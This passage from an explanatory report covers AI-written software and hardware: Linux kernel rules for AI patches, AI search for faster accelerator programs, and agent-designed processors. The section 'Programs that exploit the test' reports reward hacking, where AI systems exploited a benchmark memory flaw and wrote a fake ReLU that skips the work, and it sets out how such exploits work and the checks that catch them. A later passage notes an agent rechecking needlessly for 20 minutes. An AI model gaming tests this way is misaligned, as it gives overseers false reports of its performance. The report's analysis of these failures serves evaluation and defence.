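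In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations happens first. AI-written code can contain one even when an expert supervises the work. In October 2026, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a fix for a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. The fix made an artificial benchmark 23 times faster, though Torvalds expected a much smaller gain in normal use. Reviewers then found a race condition in it, and Torvalds handed the work to a developer who had tackled the problem before, as reported in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

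Error handling is also hard to test without a device that fails. Cabé's slides on code review include a driver for a chip that measures voltages. The driver compiles and works until a reading fails. Its measuring loop then ends permanently, and later requests wait forever.

Someone also has to set up the physical device. In March 2026 a FreeBSD user asked how long it would take to adapt the Wi-Fi driver to a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that connects its Broadcom chip differently. About two weeks later, Varankin (2026) reported in a follow-up message that the board could reach the internet. He had to patch FreeBSD's kernel and correct the file that describes the board's hardware, and he called the code "a mess".

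### The load on reviewers

AI-written patches add to maintainers' work, much as they added to reviewers' work at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Zephyr had more than 1,200 proposed changes waiting in January 2026, and Cabé listed extra "noise" among the drawbacks of AI. One Linux reviewer gave up memory-management duties because of the time lost to poor AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

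Torvalds credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in a recent kernel version, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. One part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, which saves maintainers work if the fixes are good.

Maintainers have begun to use AI for reviewing too. In 2025 Levin thought checking every patch with language models would be too expensive. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that by August 2026 kernel developers had funding to use Meta's models for these checks, and that they run several models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This may catch many ordinary mistakes, but the models have no more access to an undocumented chip than the patch's author had.

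On 3 August 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux directory for unfinished drivers, announced that he would reject AI-generated patches to it unless they fixed a confirmed security vulnerability. According to *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), he did this because the directory exists mainly to train new developers. Maintainers deliberately leave easy clean-up jobs in it, and beginners learn little when a model does them.

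### Who owns code that a model has rewritten

Linux's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code under the same terms. Some other licences require little more than keeping the copyright notice. If a model reads a driver and writes a similar one, the result might be an independent work or a disguised copy that the original licence still covers.

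Some critics called Varankin's method "license laundering". Companies have long used clean-room design to avoid copying. One team studies the original product and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. Varankin's two agents divided the work similarly, but the description came from the Linux source code, and the model that wrote the new driver had probably seen that public code in training. Defenders reply that the driver mostly records how the chip works, and that translating such facts for another operating system is ordinary engineering.

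The same dispute applies to code going into Linux. When someone asked Levin about licensing in 2025, he said he assumed he could use whatever a model produced. Some readers of Corbet's article agreed, arguing that learning from code is not copying it. Others answered that copyright law treats people and programs differently, so a model's output might inherit the copyright of its training data. In June 2026, Ellie (2026) warned the kernel's developers in *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets* that models sometimes reproduce training text unasked, and that Linux could be absorbing snippets under unknown licences. A reviewer can't easily rule this out, because a snippet could come from any program in the training data.

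### Linux's rules for AI-assisted patches

The Linux kernel project allows AI-assisted code under rules that grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025 and arrived with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, all code must be compatible with version 2 of the GPL. The person who submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing and take full responsibility. That person, not an AI agent, must also add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to contribute the code.

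The rules also asked contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag, which at first named the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising. In the mailing-list discussion, one developer pointed out that contributors will stop adding the tag if maintainers ignore patches that have it.

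By October, Levin was proposing to drop the tag. Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to that point carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it, so maintainers couldn't tell from a missing tag whether AI had been used. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are useful even if some people break them. Torvalds rejected restricting particular tools and said developers should understand their code, whatever they use to write it.

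At their summit on 8 October 2026, maintainers agreed to remove the requirement, but as of 16 October they had not yet merged the change into the kernel's documentation. The proposal keeps the rules on licensing, human sign-off and responsibility.

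## Programs that run on AI chips

Unlike a driver, which mainly has to work, the programs that do a model's arithmetic on an accelerator also have to be fast, because a company runs them around the clock on thousands of expensive chips. Engineers call these programs kernels, but "accelerator program" is clearer here because "kernel" also means the core of an operating system.

How someone writes such a program can matter more than which chip it runs on. In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 26 common AI calculations on Nvidia's B200 chip. Programs by human experts ran about 40 times as fast as straightforward versions in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models. Li and colleagues picked calculations where experts had found large savings, so the gap for ordinary code is smaller.

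### Why the same chip can run faster

An accelerator has a large main memory and much smaller, faster memories next to its arithmetic units. These units are so fast that they often sit idle waiting for numbers from main memory. Much of the skill in writing accelerator programs is therefore in moving each number as few times as possible.

Matrix multiplication makes up much of the work in most AI models. To multiply two N × N matrices, A and B, a chip has to do N³ multiplications and about as many additions. If it fetches both inputs of every multiplication from main memory, it reads 2N³ numbers. A and B contain only 2N² numbers, so the chip reads each one N times.

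Tiling avoids most of this repetition. The program cuts the matrices into square tiles, T numbers on a side. It copies one tile of A and one of B into fast memory, does all T³ multiplications that combine them, and adds the results to a running total for one tile of the answer. It now reads 2T² numbers for every T³ multiplications, so the total falls to

numbers read = 2N³ ÷ T

Suppose N is 4,096, each number takes two bytes, and a chip can read 4 trillion bytes and do 1,000 trillion operations each second.

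| Tile size | Numbers read | Reading time | Arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiles | 137 billion | 69 ms | 0.14 ms |
| 128 | 1.07 billion | 0.54 ms | 0.14 ms |
| 512 | 0.27 billion | 0.13 ms | 0.14 ms |

A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the job takes. Tiling cuts that time from 69 milliseconds to 0.14, making the job about 500 times faster with exactly the same arithmetic. Real chips automatically keep some recently used numbers in fast memory, so the untiled version would take less than 69 milliseconds in practice. Tiles larger than 512 would not help, because the arithmetic now takes longer than the reading, and they might not fit in the fast memory.

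The second technique is fusing, which combines several steps into one program. Many models follow a matrix multiplication with a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two separate programs would write the whole product to main memory, read it back to apply ReLU, and write the result. A fused program applies ReLU while the numbers are still in fast memory. This saves about 0.017 milliseconds on the hypothetical chip, which is useful but much less than tiling saved.

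Fusing saves far more in attention, the part of a language model that compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the comparisons fill a table of 67 million numbers. FlashAttention, a widely used program, computes the table one block at a time and never stores all of it. Fusing does little for a program whose speed is limited by arithmetic, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026).

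Sometimes a programmer can also rearrange the mathematics. Li and colleagues give the example of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The direct version updates a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix five times in a row. An expert version combines the updates on smaller 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and applies them to the large one only twice. Both versions would give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors build up, so the expert version applies the first two updates before combining the other three.

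### Searching for a faster program

An AI system can look for such improvements by trial and error:

1. Start with a slow program that gives correct answers, called the reference, and a set of test inputs.
2. Choose an earlier program from an archive, and show it to a language model with its score.
3. Have the model propose a variant.
4. Compile the variant. If that fails, send back the error messages or drop the variant.
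5. Run it on the test inputs and compare its outputs with the reference.
6. If they match, time it on the real chip.
7. Add it to the archive with its time, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
8. Keep the fastest correct program.

"Match" needs a definition, because changing the order of additions changes the rounding. A common rule accepts an output y when the reference gives r if

|y − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

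where a and b are small tolerances. If both are 0.01 and the reference gives 2, any output from 1.97 to 2.03 passes. But if the reference gives 0.005, an output of zero passes too, so this rule is a weak test for calculations with very small results.

Google's *MaxKernel* system shows how much the feedback matters. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested it on 50 calculations for Google's accelerators, called TPUs. Without feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct program for only 10 of them, even with 100 attempts at each. With up to five rounds of compiling, testing and timing, a typical run solved 48. Five such runs in parallel together solved all 50, and the best programs ran on average 1.62 times as fast as the compiler's output.

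Keeping an archive of earlier programs lets the search build on partial successes, which it cannot do with the simpler method of starting from the same program every time. Some systems also keep slower programs that work in unusual ways, in case one of them leads to a better program.

Dumoulin (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that the number of reliable timing measurements per hour, not the number of agents, limited the search. One fix to how the system restarted its test processes raised the rate of evaluation by a factor of 3.6. Two programs that share a chip can slow each other down, making the measurements unreliable, so adding agents without adding chips to test on achieves little.

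### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's version of this loop and the best-documented case of a company using one on its own infrastructure. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, an engineer marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies a function that scores the result. In 2025, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, proposed most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added better ones. AlphaEvolve runs each candidate through easy tests first and moves it on to more demanding ones only if it does well.

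**Matrix multiplication.** Google trains its Gemini models with a routine that multiplies matrices in tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the steps before and after. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. It used half of the matrix shapes that Google's own users had needed and kept the other half for a final test. The new rule made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Tile size doesn't affect which sums the routine computes, so the search could not make its results mathematically wrong.

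The gain in Gemini's training came from moving data more efficiently. People sometimes confuse it with another AlphaEvolve result, the mathematical discovery of a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

Novikov and colleagues say the search took days and that engineers would have needed several months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published alongside their paper, puts the engineers' time at weeks. Neither describes a timed comparison, so the task speed-up is clearly large but hard to quantify. The 23% and 1% gains come from the design itself and last as long as Google uses the routine.

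**Data-centre scheduling.** Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are free, those processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and m is the same ratio for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The first machine gets the job because it scores higher, and what it has left over will be balanced. The second would be left with plenty of memory but few processors to use it.

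Google tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads not used in the search, then introduced it across its fleet. Measurements afterwards showed that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be like adding 7,000. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine that can't run it.

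**A TPU circuit.** AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. The chip's designers checked and accepted the change. However, synthesis tools later in the process independently made the same saving, so the finished chip probably gained little or nothing from AlphaEvolve's change.

**Attention.** AlphaEvolve edited the compiler-generated low-level code for FlashAttention on a GPU. Engineers rarely edit such code by hand. The edits made the attention program 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster. The edited code was tested on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

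A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs and had contributed a circuit that went into the chips. It also took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of recently used data. It reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (钟, *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线，提供"进化式代码优化即服务"*, 2026).

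The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google gained only 1% on Gemini, but its engineers had already spent years tuning Gemini's training. An automated search usually finds larger improvements in code that nobody has optimised, but Google DeepMind does not describe how well tuned Klarna's code was beforehand.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

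A new chip starts with almost no programs tuned for it, and each new family of models needs more. OpenAI faced this problem with Jalapeño, its first AI chip, which runs trained models but does not train them. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported that AI had written programs for parts of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. These programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts.

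The programs covered some of the model's attention and mixture-of-experts blocks. A mixture-of-experts block contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the program has to gather scattered pieces of work and keep the chip busy. OpenAI says the figures do not apply to the whole model. It doesn't say how long its experts spent on their versions. Because the chip is so new, they probably had less time for tuning than programmers of Nvidia chips have had.

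OpenAI's team also used Codex, its coding agent, with a GPT-Astra model to bring three open-weight models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months. None of the three had been in the original production plan. This suggests that AI usefully sped up the work, since a chip is worth more if it can run a new model soon after the model's release. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how long the same team would have needed without AI.

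OpenAI designed the chip partly with this use in mind. A program for Jalapeño specifies where data sits and when it moves between cores, so its speed is easier to predict. That helps human programmers too, but it is especially useful to an agent, because a change that should make the program faster is more likely to do so when tested.

### Comparisons with human experts

*KernelBench*, a set of 250 problems from Stanford researchers, became the standard test of how well AI models write programs for AI chips. For each problem, the model receives a calculation in PyTorch and must write a faster program for it. By mid-2026 the best models appeared to write programs that ran clearly faster than PyTorch's, until Zhang and colleagues changed two things about the test.

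First, they switched on a PyTorch setting that sends matrix multiplication to faster, slightly less precise units on the chip. The setting takes one line of code, and the original test had left it off. Second, they added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. With both changes, GPT-5.5's programs fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, so on average they were slower than the code they were supposed to improve. The PyTorch setting made the bigger difference, especially on problems dominated by matrix multiplication.

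Zhang and colleagues gave each model five independent attempts, with no chance to test a program and revise it. Li and colleagues gave agents up to 350 turns per problem on D2K-Bench, with tools to compile, test and time their programs. They also ran every problem a second time, giving the agents written advice on how experts approach it but not the experts' code. The scores below are average speeds relative to the first correct program that another model, Fable 5, wrote for each problem. A failed problem counts as 0.5.

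| Author of the programs | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | |

GPT-6-Astra's programs ran 15% faster than the experts' without advice and 43% faster with it. Claude Opus 4.8's programs reached 59% of the experts' speed without advice and almost matched it with advice, so much of the shortfall came from not finding the right design. The comparison slightly favours the agents because they knew exactly which cases the benchmark would time, while the experts' programs came from general libraries that have to handle many others.

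The results on TPUs are more uneven. MaxKernel's best programs for eight calculations averaged 2.69 times the speed of the compiler's output, compared with 2.43 times for hand-tuned code. (The same paper's introduction gives 2.32 and 2.02, a similar ratio.) On one form of attention, MaxKernel's program was faster than the hand-tuned code, at 6.74 times the compiler's speed to 2.41, but on another the hand-tuned code was faster, at 4.65 times to 1.42. For plain matrix multiplication, both gained just 3% because the compiler's version was already close to the best possible.

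The newest result comes from Dumoulin's CompoundingKernel, which ranked first on three public leaderboards of SOL-ExecBench as of 11 November 2026. The benchmark compares programs with estimates of the fastest speed the hardware allows. Starting from PyTorch definitions alone, CompoundingKernel produced correct programs for all 235 problems. On the 209 problems with public leaderboards, its programs ran 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. That baseline is not the best human code, so the speedup can't be compared directly with the figures for human experts.

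### Programs that exploit the test

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote programs for Nvidia chips (CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform). Sakana claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, but the claim was soon discredited. In a later statement, included in Hackster's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code and could find other loopholes. Sakana apologised and promised to revise its paper.

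Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how an exploit of this kind can work. The test computes the right answer with the reference program, then frees the memory that held it. The candidate program allocates memory for its own output, gets the same block, and computes nothing. The test then reads that block, which still holds the right answer, and records the program as correct with an extremely short running time.

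Researchers call this reward hacking. A model can do it without being told to, because a program that skips the work scores better. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU program that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The test used only positive numbers, which ReLU doesn't change, so the program passed with a 374-fold speed-up.

Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports programs that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests programs under more varied conditions and covers the calculations used in training as well as those for running a model. Other researchers have since added checks of their own:

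- Zhang and colleagues' negative inputs catch the fake ReLU.
- MaxKernel writes its tests before the search begins and then freezes them, so the agents that write programs cannot loosen them.
- D2K-Bench runs each program again on new inputs, and searches its code and linked libraries for forbidden shortcuts. People also review whether it does the whole task.

Calculating the minimum possible running time also helps identify false speed-ups. ReLU has to read every input number and write every output number, so no legitimate version can finish faster than the memory can move those numbers. If PyTorch already runs close to that limit, a 374-fold speed-up is impossible. But the minimum depends on the method. Li and colleagues found that some legitimate programs for Muon beat the estimated minimum time because the estimate assumed the original, longer calculation. An apparently impossible speed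 is therefore a reason to read the program, which may still be legitimate.

None of these checks proves a program correct for every input. AlphaEvolve's tile rule avoided most of the problem by allowing only changes that could not alter the mathematics. A search with that restriction can't discover something like FlashAttention, so engineers who want larger gains have to do harder checks.

### From one routine to a whole model

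Amdahl's law applies to a model's running time as well as to project schedules. If a routine takes a fraction f of the total running time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f/s

If a routine takes 20% of a model's total time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, the model takes 0.8 + 0.2/1.5 = 0.933 times as long as before, or about 7% less time. Even if the routine took no time at all, the saving would be only 20%.

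The formula also explains AlphaEvolve's two figures for Gemini. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. For that to cut training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up roughly 5% of it. For Jalapeño, OpenAI does not say what share of the model's running time its selected blocks take. If they took 60% and became 1.65 times as fast, the whole model would run about 1.3 times as fast.

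The real saving can be smaller still, because production software already fuses steps and chooses among several programs for each calculation. A new program may therefore replace something better than the version in the benchmark. *KForge* (2026) makes this criticism of tests that time one program at a time. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) presents a benchmark with problems drawn from records of real use and more weight on those that take up more running time, so its scores should be a better guide to what a company would save.

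Even a speed-up of a few per cent matters at this scale. A 7% cut in running time lets 100,000 chips do the work of about 107,500. AI also makes it practical to tune more routines. When each one took an expert several weeks, only the largest were worth tuning. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads, with development time down from weeks to hours. If five routines each took a fifth of a model's running time, and agents could make all five 1.5 times as fast, the whole model would run 1.5 times as fast.

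## Writing a new circuit from a specification

AI agents also write the RTL for new chips, using much the same loop of proposing, testing and revising as they use for accelerator programs, which run on existing chips. Circuits are harder to test because their registers carry values from one clock tick to the next, so a mistake may stay hidden until a particular sequence of inputs exposes it.

### A counter and its test bench

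Suppose a specification asks for a counter that goes from 0 to 9 and then returns to 0. It should advance on each clock tick while a signal called `enable` is on, hold its value while `enable` is off, and go to 0 on `reset`. A model might write this in Verilog:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  if (reset)
    count <= 0;
  else if (enable) begin
    count <= count + 1;
    if (count == 10)
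      count <= 0;
  end
end
```

In most programming languages, the equivalent lines would work. The program would add 1 to 9, find that the result was 10, and reset the count to 0. But in Verilog, `<=` takes effect only at the end of the tick. When the count is 9, the circuit compares 9 with 10 and finds no match, so the count goes up to 10 and returns to 0 one tick late.

An agent can find and fix the bug like this:

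1. Write a test bench, which is code that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks its outputs.
2. Compile the circuit and the test bench. The compiler reports no errors, because the faulty code is valid Verilog.
3. Simulate the circuit. The test bench resets the counter, turns on `enable` and runs 12 ticks. After tick n, the count should be the remainder when n is divided by 10. At tick 10 it should be 0, but it is 10.
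4. Search the waveform, a record of every signal at every tick. It shows that the comparison failed when the count was 9, so the agent changes `count == 10` to `count == 9`.
5. Simulate again. All 12 ticks now pass.
6. Run synthesis, which here gives four registers and some gates. If the slowest path is too slow for the clock, rewrite the code and go back to step 3.

The faulty counter would have passed a test of only nine ticks. The 12-tick test keeps `enable` on throughout, so a counter that ignored `enable` would still pass.

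### A processor in 12 hours

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that carried this loop through to the layout of a whole processor. The researchers, who work at the start-up Verkor, gave the agent no instructions beyond a 219-word requirements document. It asked for a processor using RISC-V, an instruction set (the list of basic operations a processor can perform) that anyone may use. The processor had to have a five-stage pipeline, which works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different step. It also had to run at 1.6 gigahertz, average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and score as high as possible on CoreMark, a small standard test of processor speed.

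The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing difficult cases, such as a multiplication next to a branch, tick by tick. It then wrote each module with its own test bench. After joining the modules, it ran programs on both the simulated circuit and Spike, a program that imitates a correct RISC-V processor, and compared the register and memory writes from the two.

One test failed just after a jump. The pipeline had already fetched the instruction that followed the jump in memory and should have discarded it. Instead, the instruction ran and changed register 5, when the next register to change should have been register 2. The agent converted the waveform into a table, searched it with Python, and traced the fault to the logic that empties the pipeline.

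After the test programs passed, the agent used timing reports from the layout tools to revise the RTL. It carried several versions through layout. Some lost one clock cycle after each taken branch and others lost two, and the agent found that the one-cycle version could also meet its clock target.

The result, called VerCore, met timing at 1.48 gigahertz, a little below the requested speed, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare that with an Intel Celeron from 2011. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* points out that nobody has manufactured VerCore and that the agent laid it out with an academic 7-nanometre design kit. The clock speed is therefore an estimate from the tools.

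Dividing the score by the clock speed gives about 2.2 CoreMark points per megahertz. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) gives a published figure of 2.57 for the high-performance version of VexRiscv, an open-source RISC-V processor. Differences in memory and compiler settings make this a rough comparison, but VerCore's design appears to be ordinary, and it was new only because an agent produced all of it.

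Krishna and colleagues report several weaknesses. The models sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, the same mistake as in the counter. In one case, the agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. In another, it started rebuilding the pipeline to fix a timing problem without looking for simpler causes. Timing reports eventually led to corrections of such errors, but this took extra time and computing.

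The requirements also had to be measurable. Without the line about clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much worse. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide the system.

Much of this ability seems to come from public models and tools rather than Verkor's own software. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu describes taking a similar five-stage processor to layout with one workstation and a consumer AI subscription. The processor reached 1.50 gigahertz on the first try with the same design kit, and 1.55 after some adjustment.

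### The training-data objection

Many RISC-V processor designs are public, and textbooks explain the five-stage pipeline in detail. Some people in the chip industry therefore objected that the models behind Design Conductor had probably seen similar designs in training, which would make the task easier. A later paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), calls this objection "specious", but its better answer is a design with no obvious published version to copy.

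Krishna and colleagues asked a new version of the agent, using models released in April 2026, to design a circuit that implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the values a language model stores about earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Google had announced the method in mathematical form that March, and they knew of no hardware for it. The agent worked from the published description and a software version. In 80 hours it produced VerTQ, a circuit with 5,129 arithmetic units that sits between a processor and its memory. VerTQ cuts the storage needed by a factor of 4.3 and computes attention without decompressing the stored values.

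Much of the debugging concerned rounding. VerTQ uses lower-precision numbers than the software where it can, so small differences from the software were normal, but any of them might also have been a bug. The agent had to trace each one. It found a real error in the circuit that computes exponentials, which used a polynomial that was too inaccurate for some inputs. It switched to a fifth-degree polynomial:

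e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120

At x = −1, the exact answer is 0.368. The first four terms give 0.333, an error of 9%, while all six give 0.367.

VerTQ is good evidence that an agent can design a circuit it couldn't have copied whole, though it could still have borrowed parts such as multipliers from published designs. It does not show how much VerCore's design depended on training data, because the later system that designed VerTQ used newer models.

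VerTQ has had less testing than its complexity requires. The agent placed and routed it for an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and the design met its 125-megahertz target. But Verkor had few simulation servers, so the test with a complete language model covered a context of only 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. The design could still have faults that appear only after thousands of tokens.

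Krishna and colleagues report that human review limited the pace of large designs more than anything else. The agent was also sometimes too cautious, rechecking its work for 20 minutes before answering a simple question, such as how many arithmetic units the design contained.

### A slowdown that a short test missed

Itoh and Kadomoto, at the University of Tokyo, had agents write the RTL for processors while a person set the goals and approved the work. Starting from a very simple RISC-V processor, the agents built one that handles up to three instructions at once and can run them out of order, so one slow instruction doesn't hold up the rest. The researchers tested the agents' processors on a real FPGA board.

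The agents also tried a more elaborate way of predicting branches. It reduced clock cycles in a quick test of ten CoreMark repetitions, but took 9.98% more cycles over 8,000 repetitions on the board. The processor was slightly faster until repetition 238, when one of its predictors entered a state that it could not leave and that made certain memory reads wait too long.

Evaluating a design with 8,000 repetitions took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including layout time, compared with 3.9 hours in simulation. The FPGA's speed made it practical to catch the fault before choosing a design.

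The final processor scored 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz, 12% above the published score for NaxRiscv, a strong open-source design, though the two scores come from different test conditions. It also used more than twice as many of the FPGA's logic units as NaxRiscv. Records for three late changes show 11 messages from the human to the lead agent, 29 candidate designs and 115 simulations. The human therefore supervised the work, but the agents did most of it.

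### Frostbite

Agents have also attempted more original architectures. Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, reported an AI accelerator called Redwood. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system produced the RTL, tests, formal proofs and firmware from it in under two weeks, according to *Redwood* (2026). For its next chip, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite, the company left the architecture to the agents too.

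Frostbite uses interaction nets, a way of computing that dates from 1990. A program becomes a network of nodes, and the chip runs it by repeatedly replacing connected pairs of nodes. The rules ensure that no two pairs ready for replacement overlap, so the chip can process them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none can attack another. The search takes 3,183 replacements, but the longest chain in which each replacement depends on the one before is 262 steps, so about 12 can happen at once on average.

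An ordinary high-performance processor needs a lot of circuitry to find which instructions it can run at the same time. Frostbite can omit much of that circuitry. Because each value has only one owner, the chip can also keep data in small memories close to where it is needed.

People chose 25 test programs. The agents tuned the design on ten of them, and the company held back the other 15 for the final evaluation. The agents started with research papers and simple Python models, then wrote a 141-page specification. The team deleted it after the first RTL showed that many of its estimates were wrong. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested them on a fast software model of the chip.

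Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core over all 25 programs, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). The figure was 6.02 on the ten tuning programs and 3.83 on the other 15. The overall result is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios instead of adding them:

6.02^(10/25) × 3.83^(15/25) = 4.59

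The 3.83 figure is a better guide to how Frostbite would perform on new programs. It is still a large design gain if it holds up, but it comes from power models because nobody has manufactured the chip.

The comparison was also fairly easy for Frostbite. Architect Labs does not name the rival core but calls it modern and "superscalar", meaning it can start more than one instruction per clock cycle. TechSpot describes it as a simple core that runs instructions in order, like those that handle background tasks in phones. A core can fit both descriptions and still be slower than the fastest cores in laptops or servers. Some test programs were also 64 times smaller than in the standard benchmark they came from, which may favour a chip with small local memories. Frostbite can't run existing x86 or Arm software, and programmers have to write for it in a language called Vine.

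### Lower scores on benchmarks

Early tests of AI-written Verilog used short, separate modules, and the best systems now get over 95% of them right. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of 44 modules, some of which were parts of real processors or had to work with other modules. The best single models solved 31% on their first try, and a system of several cooperating agents solved 37%. These figures average the pass rates for three types of module, so the nine processor parts count as much as the 29 self-contained modules. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and most of them had no tools for testing and revising their code.

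Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, tested newer agents with full access to tools. The agents had to write circuits that run small language models, such as versions of Llama and Gemma, and match a reference exactly. In a separate task, they had to make a working circuit at least 5% faster without making it more than 2% larger. The benchmark multiplies the two success rates:

score = 100 × (share of designs accepted) × (share of designs improved)

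Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 25.0. This makes the agent look weaker than its separate results do, since it averaged 52% on building circuits and 48% on improving them. Agents did better when they could adapt a working circuit. On the four models they attempted both ways, they succeeded in 58% of attempts with a circuit to adapt and 34% without one.

Most of the difficulty came from values that the circuit stores between steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a circuit saves a result twice because the next module is busy. The stored data is wrong at step 2, but the chosen token stays correct until step 6. In one experiment, agents told only about wrong outputs succeeded in 144 of 384 attempts. When the feedback also identified the first wrong stored value, they succeeded in 295, and each accepted design took 6.5 hours of agent time instead of 13.4.

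Even designs that passed every test often contained faults. 148 designs passed all the tests available to the agents but failed the final checks. Wang and colleagues later ran 69 accepted designs on new inputs, and 45 failed at least once, most often when the memory was slow to respond or after a reset in the middle of a run. Although 96% of the individual test runs were correct, a company can't ship a chip that sometimes fails.

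Agents score even lower when they have to take a design all the way to a layout. In October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI for chip design, released Build-a-Chip-Bench. The best agent, powered by Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测* reports that ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, said the test was harder than earlier ones because it covers the whole design process.

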